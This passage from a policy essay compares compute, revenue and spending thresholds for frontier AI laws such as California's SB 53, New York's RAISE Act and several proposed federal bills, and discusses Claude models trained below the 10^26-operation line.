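A company's income can differ from its research budget, as the startup with no revenue shows. Investors can fund a very powerful model years before anyone buys it, and during that time SB 53 would give the developer only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test handles this case better, but it handles the third developer worse if we care about the size of its model.

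California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis received by the California Assembly in September 2025 describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies set their own standards, and the framework only has to explain whether and how they deal with the risks. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to cover internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders, and risks from models the company uses only internally. These are the kind of entity-based requirements Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, although the clause on weights would not cover their example of a stolen training method. A large developer can also be fined for ignoring its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises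 that companies used to make voluntarily, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons.

The statute requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified *frontier* model, as a commentary in the National Law Review says. A large frontier developer therefore needs no such report for a model that it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is. The Assembly's analysis describes the requirement more broadly, as a report "for each released model".

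*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The trigger for coverage affects that evidence, since the state will learn least about the models and companies it leaves out.

### Claude models under the line

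The difference over frontier models might have mattered only to lawyers if the leading models had all been far above the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has access to figures that outsiders can only estimate.

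The total seems to include reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification to that effect. The two totals may still differ slightly, since it is unclear how either would treat failed runs or artificial training text. A reply to the post points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to be above the threshold. If even one of them is, Anthropic's revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It would then need a framework, but not a transparency report for each of the smaller models. Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models anyway, but a competitor with the same computing budget might not.

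This is strong evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that compute is a failing proxy, and it goes further than they did. They expected such laws to become too broad, because the most powerful models of the next few years would pass any threshold drawn in 2025, but the law turned out to be too narrow for many Claude models.

It also weakens two of Arnold and Bernardo's arguments. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude have usually been too high, so outsiders had not been able to verify it. In the forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for some of the Claude Opus models, but now thinks the real number may be about a quarter of that. That would put them just below the threshold, where questions about what to count do matter.

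A legislature could lower the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. That threshold would cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, but it also covers more developers whose models are far from the frontier, and legislators will have to lower it again if training becomes more efficient.

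Another possibility is to use a different property of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Reinforcement learning comes later, so a limit based only on pretraining loss would miss improvements like the one that made o1 so capable.

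Kaplan also says that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with a fairly cheap final training run, because a company can first use huge amounts of computing power on experiments. A threshold for a company's yearly research spending includes those experiments, while a threshold for one training run leaves them out. On this evidence, spending is the better sign of who is at the frontier, though that could change if somebody learned to do the research cheaply as well.

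The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the legislature would have to enact any new threshold.

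### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally had a trigger closer to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also counted some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, so it might have covered some that were cheap but capable. The final amendments adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. This gave companies a consistent rule in both states, but both laws now have the same weakness over models below the computing threshold. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

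By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much they regulate models and how much they regulate companies.

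| Proposal | Rules about models | Rules about companies |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions |
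| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revision) | No binding federal safety standards | The July version set duties according to the developer's size |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which included independent audits and incident reports among those duties.

A power to block dangerous models could again discourage developers from looking for danger, but the risk is smaller here because the government would also set up evaluations, so a developer couldn't escape the rule by skipping its own tests. Placing evaluators inside the company would reduce the risk further. The MONITOR Act depends most on what counts as an advanced model and as a release, and a model that a company uses only internally may never need approval. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White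 House's SI Force has already required frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

California may go further in the same direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

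Such a cap would be very hard to write as a rule about models, because whether AI is designing its successor depends on what work the company gives it and how closely people supervise that work. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August describes Anthropic, because the same model could lead half of the research at one company and none at another.
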